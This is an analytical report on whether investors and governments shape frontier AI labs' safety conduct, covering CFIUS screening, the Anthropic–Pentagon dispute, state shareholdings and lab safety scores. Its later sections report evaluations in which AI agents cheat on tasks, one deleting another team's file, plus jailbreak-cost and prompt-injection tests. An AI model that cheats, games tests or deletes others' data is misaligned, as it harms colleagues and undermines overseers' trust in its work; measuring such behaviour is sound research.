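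The proposed criteria concern the investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They don't limit the programme to a list of countries. The law firm Pillsbury expects frequent filers from low-risk countries to benefit most. UAE investors file often, with 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, behind only China and Japan. But G42's past links to Chinese companies could count against Abu Dhabi, although G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings.

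Government funding gaps have slowed reviews for all investors. CFIUS must stop its clock when Congress fails to fund its member agencies, which happened three times between October 2025 and April 2026, for more than 120 days in total. For example, if CFIUS accepted a notice on 1 December 2025 and took the full 90 days, it would have finished around 19 May instead of 28 February.

| CFIUS in 2025 | Number |
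|---|---|
| Declarations | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 |
| Notices | 207, of which 114 went to investigation |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| Notices with conditions or mitigation | 25 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

CFIUS cleared 66% of declarations in 2025, down from 78% in 2024, and doesn't explain the fall. It still cleared 67% of all deals in the first stage of review, not counting days when the review clock was stopped.

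A delay of several months is a serious problem for a lab in the middle of a funding round, so the lab and its investors have a strong reason to agree on passive terms that need no review. This incentive probably does more to keep foreign states out of labs' boardrooms than the two presidential orders in 2025 did, but it also means the government never sees the contracts.

### Should the US screen more of these stakes?

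Supporters of allied investment argue that it helps the US compete with China. American labs need enormous sums for compute, and a passive foreign shareholder helps pay without learning how the models work. Turning Gulf funds away might push them towards Chinese companies, which Saudi Arabia already does business with. A large stake also gives the US some leverage over the investor. MGX has made about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares, and Washington could freeze those shares in a crisis.

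People who want tighter screening can reply that formal rights are a poor measure of influence. A government that holds small stakes in several labs, sells them sites and electricity, and may fund their next rounds has more influence than any one of its contracts gives it. CFIUS lists repeated investments in a single sector among its concerns, but it can consider them only when it has the authority to review a deal.

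Biddle's objection to Abu Dhabi's stake is different, since he opposes an authoritarian government owning any part of the company. CFIUS couldn't act on that objection even with wider powers, because its job is to assess national security. CFIUS's strongest critics in Congress don't seem to be focused on the Gulf either. According to Dechert, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party has pressed for tighter restrictions on Chinese investment, especially in technology, data and land.

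The disagreement is about whether passive stakes are really passive. There is no public evidence that a state fund has changed a lab's safety decisions, so a ban on these stakes would be hard to justify, but there is also no good way to check. A modest fix would be to require a declaration, with copies of any side agreements, whenever a state-controlled fund buys, say, 1% or more of a frontier lab. The parties would file a few pages and wait 30 days, and CFIUS would learn whether the funds have undisclosed rights. The public would not find out unless Congress changed the confidentiality rules, and another federal funding gap could delay the purchases for months.

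### Britain, Europe and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government when they take more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give the buyer material influence over the company, a test that the UK competition authority also applied to Microsoft and OpenAI.

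Unlike CFIUS, the British government can review buyers of any nationality, including British ones. If Anthropic were a British company, ministers could examine Amazon's stake in it as easily as MGX's. They would still have to find a national security risk, so they couldn't intervene just because a cloud company wanted faster releases.

In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow a foreign investment, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a reform that would make every member state screen foreign investments in the most sensitive sectors, including AI. France already does this. A buyer from outside the EU needs approval to take more than 25% of the votes in a French AI company such as Mistral, or more than 10% if the company is listed. Mistral's biggest outside investor, the Dutch company ASML, owns about 11%, which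 would be too little to require approval even if ASML were based outside the EU.

China controls foreign money in AI more tightly. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry began looking into the purchase within days, and in April 2026 the authorities ordered the parties to undo it. Bloomberg reported the same month that officials had told several Chinese AI companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others.

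The Chinese approach removes the problem of small passive stakes, because officials can refuse any of them. It also leaves Chinese labs more dependent on their own government, which can decide who funds them.

### Labs that check ownership themselves

Labs can apply their own ownership tests, though so far they have mostly applied them to customers. Anthropic's September 2025 rule bars any company from using Claude if it is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if they operate from another country. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

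Anthropic gave up sales for a security reason when it barred majority Chinese-owned customers, and it did so while raising money. The rule is simpler than CFIUS's tests, because Anthropic only needs to know who owns the customer, but it is also easier to get around. A customer that is 49% Chinese-owned is allowed even if its Chinese shareholder makes the important decisions. OpenAI blocks users in China by location but doesn't seem to have published a similar ownership rule.

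A private lab can screen its shareholders too, since it usually has a say over who buys its shares. In 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for the stake that FTX was selling. Anthropic gave up most of that power when it went public. Anyone can now buy its Class A shares on the stock market, so a foreign state no longer needs the company's agreement to buy several percent of it.

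## How a lab's own government gains leverage

Foreign investment review is meant to protect American labs from other countries' governments, not from their own. The US government buys from the labs, decides which of their products need export licences and can investigate them. In 2026 it also tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are defence contractors, so the dispute is a good test of whether the government gains leverage over a lab through its investors.

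### The dispute over Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account and sets out facts that neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically because it couldn't see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery.

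In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. Defence officials said the limits were unnecessary because such uses were already illegal.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply goods the country needs. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

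Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own classified deal with the Pentagon the same day. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and that the government shouldn't label Anthropic a risk.

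Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested partly on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic hostile and complained about its statements to the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no real basis for suspecting sabotage. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

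The ruling changed less than it seemed to. Michael announced a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer said the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

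On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant only deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable. CCIA filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it explains both positions clearly.

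In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) reasonably argues in the department's defense that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to stop the supplier's other customers from dealing with it.

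On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

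If the September decision stands, a lab that writes safety limits into a military contract risks being excluded from military work. The decision is about limits on how a customer uses a model, so it wouldn't directly penalise a lab for delaying a release. But a lab that saw how Anthropic was treated might be less willing to argue with the government about usage limits or release delays.

### How a designation reaches investors

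A supply chain designation normally works through contracts. The department excludes a supplier from its national security systems and tells its main contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on those systems. A contractor then has to find where it has built the banned product into its work and replace it. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to put the restriction into contracts with defence companies.

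Hegseth's announcement went much further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon under a 2022 contract, shared with Oracle, worth up to $9 billion. Read literally, the announcement would have required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic and selling Claude, and perhaps to get rid of their Anthropic shares, if they wanted to keep their military business. Anthropic relies on those three companies for much of its computing and sales, so it could have survived losing Amazon as a shareholder much more easily than losing Amazon's computers.

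The government's lawyers later conceded that no law let Hegseth ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. They also told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Lin still thought the threat mattered, because the department could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to companies that had dropped Anthropic.

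Before any court had ruled, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched from Claude to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a percent of its annualised revenue in early March. By Anthropic's estimate, the government could cost it at least 20 times as much by scaring off other customers as by cancelling the Pentagon agreement.

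The penalties never took full effect, because Lin's first order came within a month. Anthropic's sales grew quickly through the rest of the year, but that is weak evidence of what an unblocked boycott would have done.

### What the investors did

Amazon had the most at stake but said very little. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Several other investors also kept quiet in public. One feared making things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth far more than its part of the $9 billion cloud contract, so Jassy's caution probably had more to do with Amazon's wider relationship with the government, including antitrust cases and other federal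 business.

Amazon was willing to object as part of a group. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that on 4 March a trade association whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about the use of the designation in a procurement dispute, without naming Anthropic. Four trade groups later filed an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic.

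Google doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the two limits, although some of its employees personally filed a brief. In early March, Google, Amazon and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. This probably helped Anthropic more than a statement of support would have, because customers could see that three large contractors didn't accept Hegseth's version of the ban. Microsoft also filed a brief backing Anthropic's request for a court order, despite owning a far smaller stake than Amazon or Google. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he hoped the two sides would work it out, but that it wouldn't be the end of the world if they didn't.

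The venture capital firms did more in private. Reuters reported that Lightspeed and Iconiq had spoken to Anthropic's executives and to other investors about possible solutions, and that some investors had called contacts in the administration. Some were annoyed with Amodei, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some investors thought that if Amodei was seen to give in, he would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of the company's stance.

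Investors also disagreed about how much the fight would hurt. Fortune (2026) quoted a fund manager who expected no real damage because the Pentagon was only one customer. Foundations and funds including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though none is a known shareholder.

No public report names an investor that asked Anthropic to drop either limit. Investors wanted a settlement, and some may have pushed harder in private than they told reporters. Anthropic still kept both limits after the threats, and it had made its main concessions before them, in 2025.

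There is also no public evidence that officials asked Amazon or any other shareholder to pressure Anthropic. They didn't need to, because fear of losing government business could at once influence Amazon, Anthropic's customers and companies that owned no shares in it.

The Pentagon dispute didn't deter new investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May while the designation under the second law was still in force, and listed its shares in November after losing in the appeals court. Its prospectus included the dispute among its risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most of these investors had no government contracts to protect.

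### Washington as a shareholder

The US government has recently begun taking shares in companies it considers strategic. None of its known stakes is in a frontier lab, but the terms of these deals show what it might gain from a stake in one.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants Intel had been awarded but not yet received. The government got no board seat or special access to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. A stake in an AI lab on the same terms would give the government almost no formal power to make demands of the lab.

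The Intel deal also shows that a government can have leverage over a company before it owns shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and the government was still holding the grant money. Intel warned its other shareholders that the government's powers over laws and regulations might limit the company's choices, but the government would have had the same powers without owning any shares.

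In June 2025, the U.S. government got a golden share, a single share with special veto rights, in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad or close certain plants. The president can also appoint a director. Trump holds these powers personally while he is in office, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

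The share had an effect within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, then dropped the plan after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto.

A golden share in a lab would give the government more power than a 10% stake on Intel's terms. Its effect on safety would depend on which decisions needed the government's consent. Requiring consent before the lab moved model weights abroad could improve security. If the share copied the U.S. Steel rule on investment, the lab would need the president's permission to cut its spending on data centres, which would make it harder for the lab to slow down. A veto over withdrawing products could stop the lab from taking a dangerous model off the market.

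In February 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a US sovereign wealth fund, but the plan has stalled, and departments have made their own deals instead. In July 2025, the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, guaranteed it a minimum price, and agreed to buy its magnets. A similar deal with a lab would make the military both its customer and its part-owner. Unlike a fund with independent managers, a department could easily use its shares to support its own purchasing.

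In July 2026 OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving 5% of the company to a US fund. The stake would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and $62.5 billion, or around $180 for each American, at the price it was seeking in November. No terms seem to have been published. Holders of ordinary OpenAI shares have no say over the directors, so the fund could demand safety information or a voice in releases only if it negotiated for those rights.

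### A public voice or a reason to hurry

The best argument for public stakes is that AI could make a few companies extremely rich using technology that affects everyone. A public fund could pay out some of the gains, as Alaska's oil fund does. It could also vote its shares for more caution and publish its votes, as Norway's fund does. Private shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from an AI disaster, whereas a government answers to many of the people who would suffer from one.

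But whoever controls the shares would have that voice. The president holds the U.S. Steel veto, and the same president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic over its safety limits. The public would get a more reliable say if independent trustees held the stake with a duty to consider safety, though Congress would have to write that into law and later administrations would have to respect it.

The opposite worry is that a government that owns part of a lab will want it to grow quickly. This seems a real concern, but a small stake would add little to the financial incentive the government already has through tax. The federal government takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, and a 5% stake would add 5% of the remaining 79%, or about four cents on each dollar of profit. Shares might still matter more politically than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI pays little or no tax while it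 loses money and a rising share price is an easy success to announce.

A stake in only one lab would be more troubling. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and blacklisting Anthropic moved $50 billion of market value to OpenAI, it would gain $2.5 billion. The government had no such stake in February 2026, and it still replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within a day. Equal stakes in every lab would remove this incentive, but the government would still gain whenever the whole industry sped up.

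Owning a stake in a lab could also restrain a government. If the US government had held 5% of Anthropic at its flotation value of about $1.1 trillion, a blacklisting that cut the share price by a tenth would have cost it about $5.5 billion. This probably wouldn't have stopped Hegseth, because the loss would have fallen on the Treasury, not his department.

### Which levers needed shares

| Lever | Did the government need shares? | Example |
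|---|---|---|
| Stop buying from a lab | No | Agencies dropped Claude in early 2026 |
| Scare contractors away from a lab | No | Hegseth's announcement of 27 February |
| Require a licence before a lab shares a model | No | The 18-day order on Mythos and Fable in June |
| Obtain safety commitments | No | Delaware and California, from OpenAI in 2025 |
| Veto a company's decisions | Only a golden share, and a contract could do the same | U.S. Steel |
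| Collect part of the gains | No, because taxes do this too, but shares also capture a rising price | Intel |
| Vote for directors | Yes | No known case at a frontier lab |

In the Anthropic dispute, Washington's leverage came mainly through contracts rather than investors, and it threatened Amazon more as a supplier than as a shareholder. This supports the dependence view. The dispute resembles the Gulf states' trade of capital for chips, in which the valuable concession was also a government permit.

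Some evidence could still change this conclusion. Emails showing that officials asked Amazon or Google to press Anthropic would mean that investors were a channel for government pressure after all, particularly if Anthropic then conceded. Researchers could also compare how long contractors with and without shares in Anthropic kept selling Claude. If Amazon and Google continued for longer, their shares probably helped to protect Anthropic, but if both groups stopped at about the same rate, the shares didn't matter much.

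The most useful test of a public stake is whether the government treats the company differently after buying shares. If Intel gets easier export licences or more federal orders than similar chip makers, a government stake in OpenAI could be expected to bring favours too, and its rivals would have reason to worry. The terms of any OpenAI deal would show more directly what the government wanted, especially whether it asked for test results, a veto over releases or only a financial return.

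## Whether the investor mix predicts a lab's conduct

If suppliers and states influence the labs they invest in, we would expect labs with more of their money to release models faster or protect them less. The public record doesn't fit this well, since the labs with the largest cloud shareholders score best on safety. But there are so few frontier labs that even a perfect pattern could easily be due to chance.

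### What to measure

On the investor side, the comparison needs to show which kinds of investor own shares (chip companies, cloud companies or states) and who controls the votes. Exact percentages would be better, but most labs don't publish them.

Conduct is harder to measure. The broadest attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Overall scores range from 0 to 4.3. The relevant areas include safety frameworks, which are companies' written rules for judging and handling dangerous models; risk assessment, which includes testing by outsiders; and information sharing, which includes incident reports.

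Companies score higher on the index for openness and, in part, for agreeing with the institute that publishes it. One indicator is whether a company took part in the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

Other groups test models instead of companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security start-up, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is building new ones with Nvidia.

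*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-industry shareholders | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Nvidia | None | Nvidia | Nvidia, ASML |
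| Cloud shareholders | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Microsoft, Amazon | Alphabet owns it | None known | Microsoft, a very small stake |
| State-backed shareholders | MGX, Qatar, GIC, Temasek | MGX, Temasek | None | MGX, Qatar, Humain | Bpifrance |
| Who controls the votes | Founders and a trust | A nonprofit foundation | Alphabet | Elon Musk | Not fully public |
| Published a full safety framework, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
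| Safety framework grade, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | D | F |
| Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F |
| Governance grade, July 2026 | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information sharing grade, July 2026 | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |
| Overall index score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| FAR.AI safeguard test, July 2026 | Held | Held | Broke for under $300 | Broke for under $300 | Not tested |
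| Gray Swan cheating rates, December 2026 | 4.1% to 14.1% | From 0.8% | 8.0% to 62.8% | 50.9% | No figure reported |

The biggest gap in the table is the security of model weights. Labs describe their own standards, but no outsider seems to publish a comparison of how well each lab would protect its weights from theft. FAR.AI's test covers misuse by people who already have access to a model through its normal service.

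### Do labs with similar investors behave alike?

Four of the five labs have sold shares to both a chip-industry company and a state-backed investor, so whether a lab has such investors can't explain why the four differ. Anthropic and xAI have both taken money from Nvidia, MGX and Qatar, yet Anthropic has the best index score and xAI the second worst. Google DeepMind has taken no outside money and comes third.

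Voting control doesn't predict the labs' scores either. Anthropic's founders and Musk are both hard for outsiders to overrule, but their labs' scores are two points apart on a 4.3-point scale. This fits the insulation view, the view that a protected founder's motives matter more than the shareholders'.

Cloud ownership is the only investor trait that perfectly separates the higher-ranked labs in the index from the lower-ranked ones. The three labs with big cloud shareholders take the top three places, which is the opposite of what the influence view predicts. Cloud companies might push for safer models because they have to sell them to banks and hospitals, but lab size is a likelier explanation for much of the pattern. Cloud companies back labs that look likely to succeed, and those labs can afford safety teams. Size can't explain everything, because xAI belongs to one of the world's most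 valuable companies and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The pattern also does not hold on other measures. In FAR.AI's test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was as cheap to break as xAI's Grok 4.5. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

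Even the order of the top two labs depends on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. The three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and the two Anthropic models in 7.8% to 9.1%, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's. The newer test used newer models and different tasks, and nothing suggests that the change in order was related to investors.

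Labs with different owners have acted alike on some important decisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses and gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three would want rivals to stop at the same time.

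### One investor in several labs

If an investor imposed its own standards on every lab it funds, those labs should become more alike. MGX is the best test among state investors because it has invested in three frontier labs, and it took part in funding rounds for all three between the institute's winter 2025 index and its July 2026 one. The labs' grades moved slightly further apart over that period, as Anthropic's stayed at C+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's fell from D to F.

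The two labs' scores probably fell by less than their letter grades suggest. OpenAI is 0.02 points short of a C+, and xAI is 0.05 short of a D-. MGX also invested at different times, and a few months may be too short for any influence to show.

Nvidia has invested in four of the five labs, those ranked first, second, fourth and fifth. It is also investing more, including $10 billion in Anthropic's private share sale in November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A company with that much money in both the best and the worst performers doesn't seem to be enforcing any standard.

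Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which Amazon has invested in, are next to each other at the top of the index. This isn't evidence that sharing an investor made them converge, because they already shared the top grade in winter 2025, before Amazon had invested in OpenAI.

### One owner, several models

Google's models offer the cleanest comparison because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and pays for every model it trains. In Gray Swan's test, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those rates span about 55 percentage points, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only about seven points apart.

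Cheating rates also vary among Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The estimates are imprecise (Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between labs may mean nothing.

A model's cheating rate depends on how its developers trained it, and labs have been getting better at reducing cheating. The owner could still affect the rate by deciding how much time and money goes into this work. But a study that compared one model per lab could make Google look nearly as good as Anthropic or worse than xAI, depending on the models chosen.

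### Before and after the money arrived

Anthropic and OpenAI have each revised their safety policies several times while raising money, so it is possible to check which came first.

| Investment | Change in safety policy | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's first Anthropic deal, 25 September 2023 | Anthropic's first safety framework, 19 September 2023 | Policy, by 6 days |
| Amazon's next $4 billion for Anthropic, 22 November 2024 | Anthropic's rewritten framework, 15 October 2024 | Policy, by 38 days |
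| Anthropic's round co-led by MGX, 12 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, 24 February 2026 | Investment, by 12 days |
| Microsoft's largest OpenAI deal, 23 January 2023 | OpenAI's first safety framework, 18 December 2023 | Investment, by 11 months |
| OpenAI's SoftBank-led round, 31 March 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them, 15 April 2025 | Investment, by 15 days |

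Two of the changes weakened a policy, and both came about two weeks after a large investment. The timing looks suspicious, and someone who holds the influence view could reasonably ask what the investors had discussed with the labs.

But Anthropic raises money so often that a short gap between an investment and a policy change isn't surprising. It announced five large investments between September 2025 and May 2026. About 123 of the 273 days in that period fell within 30 days after one of them, so a policy change on a random day would have had about a 45% chance of coming that soon after an investment. Companies also spend months drafting such policies, so Anthropic had probably started work on this one well before the round closed.

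The two policies could plausibly have been weakened for reasons other than the labs' investors, such as competition. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time magazine that it wouldn't have helped anyone for the company to stop alone, and OpenAI's new clause explicitly mentions competitors. Anthropic also published its change on the day Hegseth threatened the company over its limits on military use, though it would be hard to rewrite a safety policy in a day.

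The best evidence against an investor explanation is that labs without such investors also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had done so, and neither needed a funding round. Competition explains all four cases, while pressure from MGX or SoftBank could explain only those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors might still have contributed indirectly by giving those two labs the money to race Google.

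Anthropic also held back a model while investors were putting in money. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Some of the attacks it wrote cost under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic then raised $65 billion before releasing Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public in June.

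This is probably the best known case, though an imperfect one, of a lab restricting a frontier model that its cloud shareholders could have been selling. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the organisations with early access, so the restriction affected them less than it affected the public. But Apple and JPMorgan Chase also got access and aren't known to be shareholders, which suggests that Anthropic chose organisations for the software they could protect. A shortage of computing power may also have made a wide release less attractive.

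OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it a few weeks later, but it would have earned little from that model anyway. By contrast, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and xAI did much the same with Grok 4 that July, although the two companies have very different investors.

### Why five labs are too few

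Suppose that investors make no difference, so the five labs could finish in any order. There are ten ways to choose which two of them come last:

*5! ÷ (2! × 3!) = 10*

xAI and Mistral, the two labs without a large cloud shareholder, hold the last two places in the index. Five labs form ten possible pairs, so a random ranking would put this pair last one time in ten. Researchers usually want a chance below 5% before they take a result seriously, and no ranking of five labs split two against three can meet that threshold.

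The table shows the chance of a perfect split for larger groups. That chance doubles if researchers didn't predict which group would do better, because they then have to count perfect splits in both directions.

| Labs in each group | Ways to split them | Chance of a perfect split, predicted direction | Chance, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 5% | 10% |
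| 3 and 4 | 35 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 1.4% | 2.9% |

A test for an effect in either direction therefore needs at least eight labs, even if the investor mix predicts conduct perfectly. Real effects are rarely that consistent, so in practice it would need many more.

Testing more models from the same few labs adds little evidence about whether the investor mix predicts a lab's conduct. Gray Swan has cheating rates for 20 models, but they come from a handful of labs, and models from the same lab share staff, money and training methods.

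Including all nine companies in the index strengthens the evidence slightly. Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, joins the group with cloud owners, whose members then rank first, second, third and sixth. Only four of the 126 possible sets of ranks (about 3%) are at least that good, and the share is about 6% if equally extreme results in either direction count. That would be suggestive if someone had chosen the grouping before seeing the scores.

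Whether a company answered the institute's survey predicts its safety score better than its investors do. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places, which would happen by chance one time in 126. Part of this link is built in, because answering the survey earns credit in the index and gives the panel more evidence to reward. Companies with something good to report may also be keener to answer.

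Researchers who try enough ways of grouping labs can easily find one that matches the labs' conduct by chance. If a researcher sorted five labs in five unrelated ways, each with a one-in-ten chance of matching their conduct perfectly, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 41%.

### Investors choose labs, and labs choose investors

Even a strong correlation between a lab's investors and its conduct wouldn't show that the investors influenced that conduct, because they may choose labs for how they already behave. A cloud company that resells a model to large businesses has reason to prefer a lab whose models rarely cause scandals. Anthropic published its first safety framework before Amazon announced its investment, so Amazon can't have imposed the framework after investing, though the two companies were presumably already talking.

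The labs' ranking also predates much of the investment. In the institute's first index, in late 2024, Anthropic came first with a C and xAI got a D-. Qatar's fund didn't invest in Anthropic until 2025, and MGX didn't until 2026. If Gulf money had determined Anthropic's level of safety, its lead should have appeared or disappeared after those investments.

Labs also choose their investors. Anthropic turned away Saudi buyers in 2024 and later accepted money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar. A lab that cares more about safety may refuse investors who seem likely to interfere, which would make its remaining investors look harmless. A lab that badly needs money may accept anyone. Its investor mix would then reflect its shortage of money, which could damage safety regardless of who invested.

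Research on start-ups shows this kind of selection. *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), by Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt, used 25 years of investments in five American technology industries to study when founders took money from established companies that might steal their ideas. Founders did so when they needed something that established firms were especially able to provide, such as large sums of money or manufacturing, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or timing.

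Like other frontier labs, Anthropic needed computing power that few companies could supply, and it could keep its training methods secret more easily than a start-up selling a physical product. Its decision to take money from Amazon and Google, which build competing models, may therefore reflect its need for chips more than its trust in those companies.

Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver reached a related result in 2009, using data on about 1,600 start-ups from the 1990s. When patents gave weak protection, start-ups were less likely to take money from a corporate investor in their own industry, but this reluctance disappeared when protection was strong. Patents protect AI models poorly, so these findings would predict few deals between labs and rival model makers. The large number of such deals suggests how valuable the computing power is.

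### Airlines with the same shareholders

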